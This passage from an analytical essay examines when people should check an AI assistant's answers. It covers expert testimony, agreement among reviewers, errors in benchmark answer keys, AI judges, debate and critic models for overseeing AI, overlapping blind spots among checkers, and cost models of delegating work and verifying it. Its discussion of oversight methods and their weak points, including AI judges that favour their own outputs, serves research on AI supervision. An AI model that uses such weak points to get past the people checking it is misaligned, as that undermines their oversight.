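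All this is feasible for questions like (a) and (b), but (c) has no agreed answer to count errors against. A pilot could measure whether engineers find such records useful or follow their advice more often, but it could measure error rates only for the kinds of claim that people can already check in other ways.

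## What is an expert's approval worth, and can an AI replace it?

When a colleague has approved advice like (c), the recommendation of a shared connection service, an engineer often has little to rely on except that approval. Philosophers call this relying on testimony. They disagree about whether people who cannot assess an expert's reasons can have good grounds for believing the expert.

### Relying on reasons one cannot assess

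The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe a claim on an expert's word, even if you could never follow the evidence yourself. If A has evidence for a claim and B has none, B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, perhaps because she knows that A has done the necessary research. B can raise objections, but only someone with A's training can tell whether they are any good, so Hardwig thinks it is sometimes irrational for her to think for herself. She can ask other experts whether A is competent, but then she depends on them too.

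Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years collecting the data, which five groups then analysed. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team reached a given number in the paper. Hardwig thinks that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the team as a whole knows the result.

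Hardwig also argues that A's belief is not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim is no stronger once B learns that A believes it. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this part of the argument but agrees that experts depend on each other. A simple calculation supports Almassi. Suppose Alice thinks the shared service has an even chance of suiting her team, and her colleague would approve it 90% of the time if it suited them and 30% of the time if it didn't. His approval should then raise her estimate to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. It is evidence for her, although it adds nothing to the evidence he already had. Hardwig is still right that her grounds depend entirely on his, so if he approved the service for bad reasons, she has no other grounds to rely on.

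### Choosing whom to believe

Alice's estimate depends on how good a judge her colleague is. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could find this out when two experts contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence. The table compares these kinds of evidence with what Bob gets from Alice's Knowledge Object, the record warning against singletons for database connections.

| Goldman's evidence | What Alice's record gives Bob |
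|---|---|
| The experts' arguments for their own views and against their rivals' | Incident reports and load tests, but no opposing argument |
| Agreement from other experts | The names of other endorsers, but not whether they judged independently |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | A name that he can ask about |
| Interests and biases | Nothing |
| Track record | Nothing yet, though names and dates would let the company compile one |

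Goldman thinks novices can seldom judge the arguments directly, but they can notice when one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and he never answers hers. This is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters can produce them without expertise.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Liu and colleagues' format has no field for interests, but adding one would be easy. Bob might want to know, for instance, whether Alice's team maintains a rival to the singleton design.

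Agreement is harder to interpret. Let X and Y stand for two experts' approvals of a claim H. The strength of the combined evidence is

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the value of X's approval alone, and the second is the value that Y's approval adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when the claim is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's approval adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

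In Alice's case, her colleague's approval has a value of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. A second, equally reliable colleague who judges independently would raise the combined value to 9 and her estimate to 90%. If he just defers to the first, her estimate stays at 75%. A Knowledge Object shows the same two endorsements in both cases. Bob's endorsement falls between the two, because he had read Alice's record but also had an incident of his own to learn from.

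Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check. A colleague whose predictions have often been right probably knows something about the subject, even if Alice can't follow his methods. For advice like (c), she will rarely have enough cases to judge his record.

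Some philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing the experts won't reliably give a novice a better justified judgement. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance. This is too sweeping as a generalisation, given the conditions for skilled intuition that Kahneman and Klein agreed on, but it is a reason to measure how reliable experts are at a particular task.

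### How often experts agree

Peer review offers the most data. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two independent committees, and *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) compiles the results. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 25.9% of 166 papers in 2014 and 23.0% of 882 papers in 2021. In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. Two committees that accepted papers at random at the 2021 rates would have disagreed on 35% of them.

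Single reviewers agree less. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) analysed reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When two independent reviewers each preferred one of the same two papers, they chose the same one 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The signal may also be getting weaker. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that two first-round judgements of the same paper at the conference ICLR had a correlation of 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 for the 2027 conference. Identical judgements would have a correlation of 1 and unrelated ones 0. Up to 2025, at least, reviewers disagreed about each paper as much as before, but fewer papers stood out from the rest, so careless reviewing does not seem to be the cause.

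Discussion brings reviewers' scores closer together. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after it. To see what agreement alone would do, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes in the scores without adding any information about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, so the actual effect may be better. But at NeurIPS in 2021, discussion hardly changed the correlation between two committees' average scores (0.575 before and 0.586 after). Several endorsers who have discussed a claim with each other may therefore be worth little more than one.

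Reviewers judge a paper's importance as well as its correctness, so their task is more like (c) than (b). Experts can agree far more often when the question is narrow. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), three experts chose which of four responses a described character would most likely make. Without seeing the answer key, all three chose its answer on 89.2% of 176 items. Those items had passed an earlier review, which probably removed the most doubtful ones.

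### How often approved answers are wrong

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Tests for AI models provide some evidence, because experts write and approve the questions and answers, and others later check them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted every problem in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, but in June 2026 its makers fixed or removed 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

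In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics tests. They excluded 86 of 202 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many fields, and repaired or excluded 30 of 50 from a test on condensed matter. The defects included wrong answers, ambiguities and missing assumptions.

A second review by the same people may not be enough to catch errors. *SALUS* (2026) reports errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. BIRD's makers had reviewed the test by hand in 2025 but left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged.

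These rates don't mean that experts are wrong 40% of the time in their ordinary work. People who build such tests look for questions that models fail, and this concentrates the errors. Suppose that 5% of the questions experts submit have a wrong answer in the key and that models solve 90% of the sound ones. Models will seem to fail all the faulty questions but only 10% of the sound ones. If the makers keep only the apparent failures, the share with a wrong key is

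0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%

Checkers also had little time. Experts spent only a few minutes on each question for Humanity's Last Exam, and the makers did not require them to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that experts had two days to review AI-written proofs, although reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. They accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, but some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were partly a matter of chance.

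*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) shows which mistakes people make when they write out their reasoning. It audits 386 logical derivations from P-FOLIO, a collection in which people recorded the premises behind each step. A language model translated the steps into formulas, and a solver tested whether each step followed from the premises its author had cited. Only 202 derivations (52%) passed every test.

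Most of the failures were in the citations. Of the 1,305 steps that the solver could test, 230 (18%) did not follow from the cited premises, but 191 of these did follow from the full set of premises for the problem. One author concluded that some German politician had sat in two named parliaments, citing the premise about the parliaments but not the premise that he was a German politician. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation and 7 to mistakes in the dataset's formulas. One of the human errors was to infer "neither" from "not both".

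About 1.6% of the tested steps contain human reasoning errors. Ansari and Liza warn that the 52% does not measure how well people reason. The automatic translation is not fully reliable either, since it was faithful for 46 of 50 sampled steps that had passed. The missing citations still matter for step-by-step approval. If Alice forgets to record that the sixty connections depend on the library's default, nobody will know to recheck that number when the default changes.

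### Evidence and accountability

An endorsement can raise the chance that a claim is true. It can also make a particular person answerable for the claim, so that they have to explain or repair the damage if it is false. Liu and colleagues use this distinction against critics who expect AI models to verify their own output. They argue that even a perfect AI checker would establish only that the output was correct, and that high-stakes work also needs a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use.

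Approval can serve one of these two functions without the other, most clearly when the expert approves without reading. Suppose that 80% of the assistant's claims are true. When Alice reads a claim carefully, she approves it 95% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The table shows what her approval is worth if she reads only some of the claims carefully and approves the rest unread.

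| Share of claims that Alice reads | Chance that an approved claim is true |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Half | 87% |
| None | 80% |

In the last row, her approval provides no evidence, yet she is as accountable as in the first. The prospect of blame may encourage her to read more, but only if people are likely to discover her mistakes. They would soon notice a wrong default but might never find out that (c) was bad advice.

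No5, a barristers' chambers, sees the same danger when an AI does legal work in stages and a lawyer signs it at the end. Dividing the work into stages doesn't help if nobody can inspect the reasoning in each one. The client is paying for a judgement that someone can explain and defend, and a lawyer who signs without seeing the reasons has let the AI replace that judgement.

Liu and colleagues are right that an AI's check does not make anyone answerable, because a model can't pay damages or lose a licence. But they combine the requirements of understanding and responsibility, which people often separate. Hardwig's physicists, for example, put their names to numbers they couldn't explain. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a growing business in insuring the results of AI work. An insurer could promise to pay for outages of the shared service without examining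 any of the argument for the service.

Accountability therefore requires a person or company that will answer for the claim, but not always an expert who has approved it. If Alice needs only compensation when something goes wrong, an AI's check and an insurance policy might be enough, but they won't be if she needs someone who can explain the design and change it at any hour.

### An AI as judge

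An AI can partly serve the other function, providing evidence that a claim is true. *Theoria* (2026) describes an AI verifier that either certifies an answer or declines to. On 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, about 77% of all the answers were right, compared with 91% of those the verifier certified and 57.5% of those it declined. Certification was therefore useful evidence that an answer was right, but the verifier certified only 105 of the answers.

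Liu and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves, and that models often do worse after trying to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Using a panel of models doesn't necessarily fix these weaknesses. *APRES* (2026) found that AI review committees disagreed with each other less than the NeurIPS committees had, and that models from the same family disagreed least. This consistency would be reassuring if the models assessed the evidence independently, but related models may share the same preferences, as repeated answers from one model share its errors.

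An AI that disagrees with an approved answer can still be very useful, because it shows people which answers to recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked exam questions on which almost every model had disagreed with the answer key, and found two wrong answers in the key to one statistics exam. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a question that several strong models repeatedly failed could go back to experts, who made the final decision. Mathematicians who wrote questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sometimes changed their own answers after reading what the models had written.

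When a strong model's answer is marked wrong, the model is often right, or at least not at fault. On three of the physics tests, Ansari and colleagues examined 152 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every attempt. Only four of the failures were the model's own errors. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong answers in the key, or grading software errors, such as rejecting a correct formula because it was written differently. However, this method can't find questions on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer, because those answers are marked correct.

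### Critics and debaters

An AI can look for faults and leave the verdict to a person. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The models they trained to criticise code found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with these critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and raised fewer false alarms. For (b), Alice could ask such a critic to find an unstated premise. She would not need to trust it, because she could check each objection herself.

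In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. The person only has to recognise a flaw in an argument when the other side points it out, rather than find it alone.

Early tests with people gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people short written arguments for two answers to difficult questions about a text, but this did not make them more accurate. Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), judges questioned human debaters who had read a story the judges couldn't see. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be defending the wrong one. In a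 similar test with AI debaters (Khan and colleagues, 2024), human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

A later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), used questions on which people already had strong opinions. Judges assessed disputed factual claims about COVID-19 with help from either two opposing AI advisers or one. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% overall compared with the single adviser. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more than sceptics, although some sceptics also moved towards the right answer.

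The researchers in all these tests needed an answer key to measure accuracy, but the judges didn't have access to it. In the story experiments, software confirmed which quotations came from the story, which is close to letting the judges look a claim up in a source. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges, debate helped if the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer directly.

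A debate about (c) would have few such quotations. One model could argue for the shared service and another for adjusting the limit in every program. The exchange might remind Alice to ask who will run the service once her colleague leaves, which neither model could know. It would help her less in deciding how much each argument should count. She would be in the position of Goldman's novice, except that she could infer even less from quick, polished replies, because a language model can produce them for either side.

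### Checkers who miss the same errors

Two debaters based on the same model might both take the old default of ten connections for granted, or both overlook the option of raising the database's own limit. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because of such shared blind spots. Human checkers can share blind spots too, with each other and with the AI.

Two checkers who each miss 20% of the errors will both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Their misses can overlap even if they don't copy each other. Suppose 75% of the errors are slips in arithmetic or logic, and 25% come from outdated ideas about good design. The first checker misses 5% of the slips and 65% of the errors from outdated ideas, which is 20% of all errors. The table shows how many errors both checkers miss when the first is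 paired with different second checkers, each of whom also misses 20% overall.

| Second checker | Slips missed | Outdated ideas missed | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses exactly the same errors | 5% | 65% | 20% |
| Has the same weaknesses but works separately | 5% | 65% | 11% |
| Is equally good at both kinds | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Has the opposite weaknesses | 25% | 5% | 2% |

The second row comes from 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.65² ≈ 11%. The checkers in that row never see each other's work, but together they still miss almost three times as many errors as the simple calculation predicts, because both find the same kind of error difficult. The checker in the last row adds the most, even though she is no better than the others on her own.

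Alice should therefore choose a second checker to catch what the first tends to miss. If an AI is good at finding slips, she might pick an engineer who has recently run both designs and ask them to concentrate on the assumptions. The engineer should also form an opinion before reading the AI's verdict, although this precaution was not enough in the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang.

She can estimate the overlap by planting, say, 50 known errors in old answers and giving the answers to both checkers separately. The share of errors that both miss is a direct estimate of the last column. It will be accurate only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, and slips are much easier to invent than outdated ideas that nobody at the company has recognised as outdated. For (c), she could take recommendations that the company later regretted, remove the outcomes, and see whether either checker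 objects to them. People who remember how those projects ended could not take part in the test.

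## When is it worth checking an AI's answer?

A second checker finds some of the errors that the first one missed, but her time costs money too. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of the check

The detection rate is the share of errors the check finds. The loss avoided is the damage an error would do if nobody noticed it, minus the cost of fixing it. Suppose the assistant gets questions like (b), about the number of connections, wrong 5% of the time. Alice finds 90% of these errors by opening the settings files and redoing the sum, and each one she finds saves the company $4,000. Checking is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $4,000 = $180 on average, far more than the $25 that fifteen minutes of her time might cost. On a test system where each error found would save only $200, checking would be worth $9, and she should accept the answer without checking.

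The rule leaves out false alarms. If Alice also rejects 4% of the correct answers, and each false alarm wastes $50, she loses another $1.90 per check on average. That hardly matters for (b), but it can determine whether (c), the recommendation of a shared connection service, is worth checking.

The rule also treats checking as all or nothing. In practice, people decide whether to use the AI at all and how carefully to check its answer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models both decisions mathematically.

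### A model of delegating and checking

In the model, a worker can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI. If she delegates it, she chooses how much effort to spend on checking the result, and she redoes the task whenever she finds an error. Her chance of success is

(1 − d) × p_w + d × [p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w]

Here d is the probability that she delegates, p_w is her own success rate and p_a is the AI's. The effort she spends on checking is s, from 0 to 1, and φ(s) is the share of the AI's errors that she finds with that effort. The expression in square brackets covers the two ways a delegated task can succeed. Either the AI succeeds, or it fails, she notices, and she succeeds at the second attempt.

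Detection rises with effort, but at a falling rate, because a worker finds the obvious errors first. In the paper's main example,

φ(s) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs)

where α is her reliability as a checker. With a reliability of 1, an effort of 0.25 finds 33% of the errors, 0.5 finds 50%, and 1 finds 67%.

Doing a task herself is equivalent to 5 × (1 − β) units of checking effort, where β is her efficiency. With an efficiency of 0.5, a task counts as 2.5 units. The same amount is added each time she redoes a task. The AI's work counts as zero.

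The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution that employs her gains 14 or loses 12, but bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. By default, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. The table shows the results for a worker with an efficiency of 0.5.

| What the worker does | Success rate | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
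| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, with a reliability of 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The last row follows from the simple rule. Correcting an error is worth 8 to her, because the difference between success and failure is 14, she succeeds 75% of the time when she redoes a task, and redoing it costs 2.5 (14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8). The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so checking gains her

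0.35 × φ(s) × 8 − s

Her net benefit is highest at an effort of 0.68, where she finds 58% of the errors. More checking would find more errors, but the extra effort would outweigh what she gained. She and the AI together succeed more often than either does alone, and she and her employer are both better off.

A checker whose reliability is below about 0.18 does best to delegate everything and check nothing. At a reliability of 0.1, for example, an effort of 0.1 would find only 2% of the errors and gain her 0.05, half of what she would lose by making the effort. When she delegates everything, her utility rises from 2.0 to 3.1, because the effort she saves matters more to her than the lower success rate. The institution's utility falls from 6.75 to 4.9, because it has more to lose from failures and gains little from her saved effort.

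The institution could not solve this by making her check harder. At a reliability of 0.1, even maximum effort would raise its utility only to about 5.7, which is less than it would get if she did the work herself. Nobody in the example is lazy or mistaken about the AI, and Huang and colleagues call her choice rational over-delegation.

### Why behaviour jumps

As the AI improves, a worker in the model switches abruptly from delegating none of a set of similar tasks to delegating all of them, because each delegated task changes her utility by the same amount. She should delegate all of them if delegating one makes her better off, and none if it makes her worse off. Delegating some but not all is optimal only if she is exactly indifferent.

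For the poor checker in the example, that point comes when the AI succeeds about 57.1% of the time. If the AI succeeded 57% of the time, she would do every task herself and succeed 75% of the time. With a slightly better AI that succeeded 58% of the time, she would delegate every task, which would lower the success rate to 58% and the institution's utility from 6.75 to about 3.1.

Becoming a better checker can have a similar effect. A more efficient worker, with a β of 0.8, does everything herself when her reliability is 0.35. At 0.36 she delegates everything and puts an effort of 0.76 into checking, but finds only about 35% of the errors. The institution's utility falls slightly, from 7.2 to 7.05, though the institution would soon gain if her reliability kept improving.

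Some changes in the model are smooth. Among workers with an efficiency of 0.5, the effort spent on checking rises gradually from zero as reliability passes 0.18. The jump in delegation also depends on the assumption that every task is alike. When Huang and colleagues let tasks vary in difficulty, the boundaries between good and bad outcomes became smoother. They also added a small penalty that grows with the square of the share delegated, to represent the trouble of fitting an AI into part of a job. With that penalty, delegation rises gradually but still very fast. The poor checker would delegate 60% of her tasks to an AI with a 58% success rate, and all of them once it reached about 59%.

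The researchers chose the numbers to make these effects visible, so the thresholds of 0.18 and 57% don't describe any real workplace. The model also has no false alarms, so the worker never redoes a task that the AI got right. Its more general lesson is that an employer can't assume staff will check an AI's work just because the employer would benefit.

### Do people weigh the effort?

The model assumes people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

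When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as one would expect if checking had become harder. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no difference in the small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Following a highlighted line is much less work than solving a maze that large. The route helped less when the AI gave it in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to translate back into movements. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more for correct answers.

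These results help explain why showing an AI's reasoning has failed to improve decisions in other experiments. Checking the reasoning may have taken about as much effort as answering the question. But errors are unusually easy to see in a maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. An error in the reasons for (c) would be harder to spot.

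Later studies suggest that money has a limited effect. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), paying for correct answers to mathematics questions raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The researchers ran the pilot mainly to test whether payment would tempt people to use forbidden tools, and they compared two separate groups, one with 60 people.

The effect of payment also seems to depend on what people are paid for. In *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), a study of misleading images and other visual content, paying people to complete a check raised their stated intention to verify by about 8%. Paying them for correct judgements did more to help them tell accurate content from misleading content, particularly over time. This is a reason for caution about rewarding workers for visible checking effort, a remedy that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi consider. In their model, a reward of 0.2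 per unit of effort lowers the reliability at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.18 to 0.14. In a real office, such a reward might also produce much visible effort that finds few errors.

People may choose a check because it is easy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot, but some of them checked the chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot. This check takes almost no effort and will miss any error the chatbot makes consistently.

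### What checking costs at work

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, calls the burden of checking a "verification tax" in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He argues that the net gain from an AI is the time it saves on a draft minus the time people spend checking it. He expects large gains where errors do little harm and work is easy to test, and small or negative gains where neither is true.

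His example of a negative gain is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. People who overestimate an AI's benefit this much will also misjudge whether its answers are worth checking.

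Frey attributes the slowdown largely to prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Checking does seem to have been demanding. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% of them said they read every line it wrote. But in the tasks for which Becker and colleagues analysed screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took only about 9% of the time. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing would account for about 11 minutes, and the task would still have taken about 108 minutes without any reviewing. The 9% figure may understate the time spent checking, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately.

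The programmers also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One mentioned a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, and said it was very hard to give the model this kind of context. Such knowledge makes an expert better at checking the AI's work, but also quicker at doing the task herself, so the AI saves her less time.

Better models appear to have changed the result. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, says the estimate for the original group stayed essentially unchanged, but that estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

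METR thinks the true gain was probably larger and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Time savings also don't show whether anyone checked the work properly. *Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster.

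### Review time in other professions

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) estimated the cost of review for a much wider range of work. They collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting, and asked experts to compare the models' work with that of human professionals. On 220 of these tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86.

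GPT-5 did the work about 90 times as fast as a professional. But suppose that an expert reviews each result and does the task herself whenever the model's work isn't better than a professional's. GPT-5's work was better 39% of the time, so the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The three terms are the model's time, the review and the redoing. The 90-fold gain in speed shrinks to about 1.12-fold (404 ÷ 360). The table also shows what happens if the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough.

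| Model | Share of work better than a professional's | Speed gain without review | With review, one attempt | With review, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have been faster without AI, because she would have had to redo most of the work she reviewed. At these review times, a single attempt by a model saves time only if the work is good enough in more than about 28% of cases.

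All of these models are old by now, and a better one would save more, but review time limits how much. If a model's work were always good enough and took as long to produce as GPT-5's, an expert who still spent 109 minutes on each review would be only 404 ÷ 113.5 ≈ 3.6 times as fast as without AI. To gain more, she would have to review faster or leave some work unreviewed.

The estimates could be off in either direction. Work that falls short of a professional's may still be usable. When experts looked again at a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. The review times come from graders who compared at least two pieces of work, so reviewing one might be quicker. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a reviewer can always tell which work is good enough, but two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. The tasks also leave out work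 that needs extensive tacit knowledge, which is likely to be among the hardest to review.

The calculation leaves out the cost of serious errors that get through. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which is a little under 2% of all its work. By the simple rule, an $86 review that always caught these cases would pay for itself if the average catastrophe cost more than about $4,700, or about $9,400 if the reviewer caught only half of them. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost more than that, but an insulting email to a customer may not.

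### When checking costs more than writing

Automatic checking costs far less than an expert's time, but it can still cost much more than generating the text it checks. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write false or misleading news articles, then had an AI agent check them by searching the web.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Ratio |
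|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Average of all articles | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

Only the two cheapest models have ratios above 100. The ratios differ so much mainly because the price of writing varies between models, while checking cost between 15 and 22 cents for every model. About two thirds of the checking cost was the estimated price of web searches.

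The ratio matters to a newspaper or website that anyone can flood with cheap articles. An individual reader can't use it to decide whether to check, because the rule doesn't include the cost of writing an answer. A 20-cent check is worth it even for an article that cost nothing to write if the article has a 10% chance of containing an error, the agent finds half of such errors, and each one would cost the reader more than about $4.

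The study also covers only claims that someone could try to look up. Its checker was an AI agent that left some claims unresolved because it had no access to experts or private records. A 20-cent check by that agent could not be expected to settle (c), which depends on what suits Alice's team.

### When the numbers are unknown

Alice could estimate every term in the rule for (a), the documented default. She could grade a sample of past answers against the documentation to find the error rate, plant some errors to see how many she catches, and look up what earlier outages cost. She could do much the same for (b).

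Most of these numbers are unknown when no source or calculation can settle who is right. If nobody can grade the assistant's design advice, nobody can count how often it is wrong. The detection rate is unknown for the same reason, and people's impressions of it are unreliable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree even about a routine check such as looking over data by eye. One reported it as successful, and another found that it made people overconfident in wrong results. The loss is often unknown too, because the team never sees what the other design would have cost. Usually Alice knows only what her colleague's time costs.

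A medical example shows how much it takes to measure a detection rate. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi estimated one for a clinician who had read 38 chest X-rays both with and without an AI's help. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the reference diagnoses, which came from ten radiologists, on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone, the AI 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI 39.5%. If the clinician started from the AI's reading each time, the detection rate was

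(0.395 − 0.368) ÷ [(1 − 0.368) × 0.447] ≈ 9%

These percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 correct readings, so the estimate depends on one X-ray. With one more correct reading it would have been about 19%, and with one fewer it would have been zero. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration of how to connect their model to data. Even this illustration needed ten experts to establish the right answers, and no panel could establish them with the same authority for (c).

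People therefore have to guess, and a wrong guess about the AI can change what they do. If the AI succeeds 55% of the time but the poor checker from the model believes it succeeds 60% of the time, she will delegate everything, although she would be better off doing the work herself. The institution's utility will then fall from 6.75 to 2.3.

Alice can still work out how large the unknown numbers would have to be to justify a check. Suppose choosing the wrong design would cost her company $20,000, whichever design that is, and two hours of her colleague's time cost $200. If he never raised false alarms, he would be worth consulting as long as the chance of an error times his detection rate was above 1%. An error rate of 20% and a detection rate of 10% would give 2%, so even a poor check can be worth making when a mistake would be expensive.

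False alarms change this, because rejecting good advice also leads to the wrong design. Suppose, as before, that her colleague catches 70% of the bad recommendations and rejects 10% of the good ones. If Alice always follows his verdict, and e is the chance that the assistant is wrong, consulting him pays if

[0.7 × e − 0.1 × (1 − e)] × $20,000 > $200

which is true if e is above about 14%. If the assistant is wrong 30% of the time, consulting him saves $2,600 on average after paying for his time. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, he costs the company $600, because he talks Alice out of more good designs than bad ones. She could reduce that risk by treating his objection as a reason to investigate further, which would cost more time. But she has no record that would tell her whether the assistant's advice on such questions is wrong 10% or 30% of the time.

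## Does sharing checks pay, and can checking keep pace with AI?

An engineer who checks one of the assistant's answers usually keeps the result to herself, so the next person with the same question has to check it again. Liu and colleagues base their economic case for Knowledge Objects on avoiding this repeated work. They argue that people leave knowledge unwritten because recording it costs more than it seems worth, but that reuse makes recording worthwhile, since 99 other developers can rely on a record that one senior engineer has validated. They give no figures for what the record costs or saves.

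### How many uses a record needs

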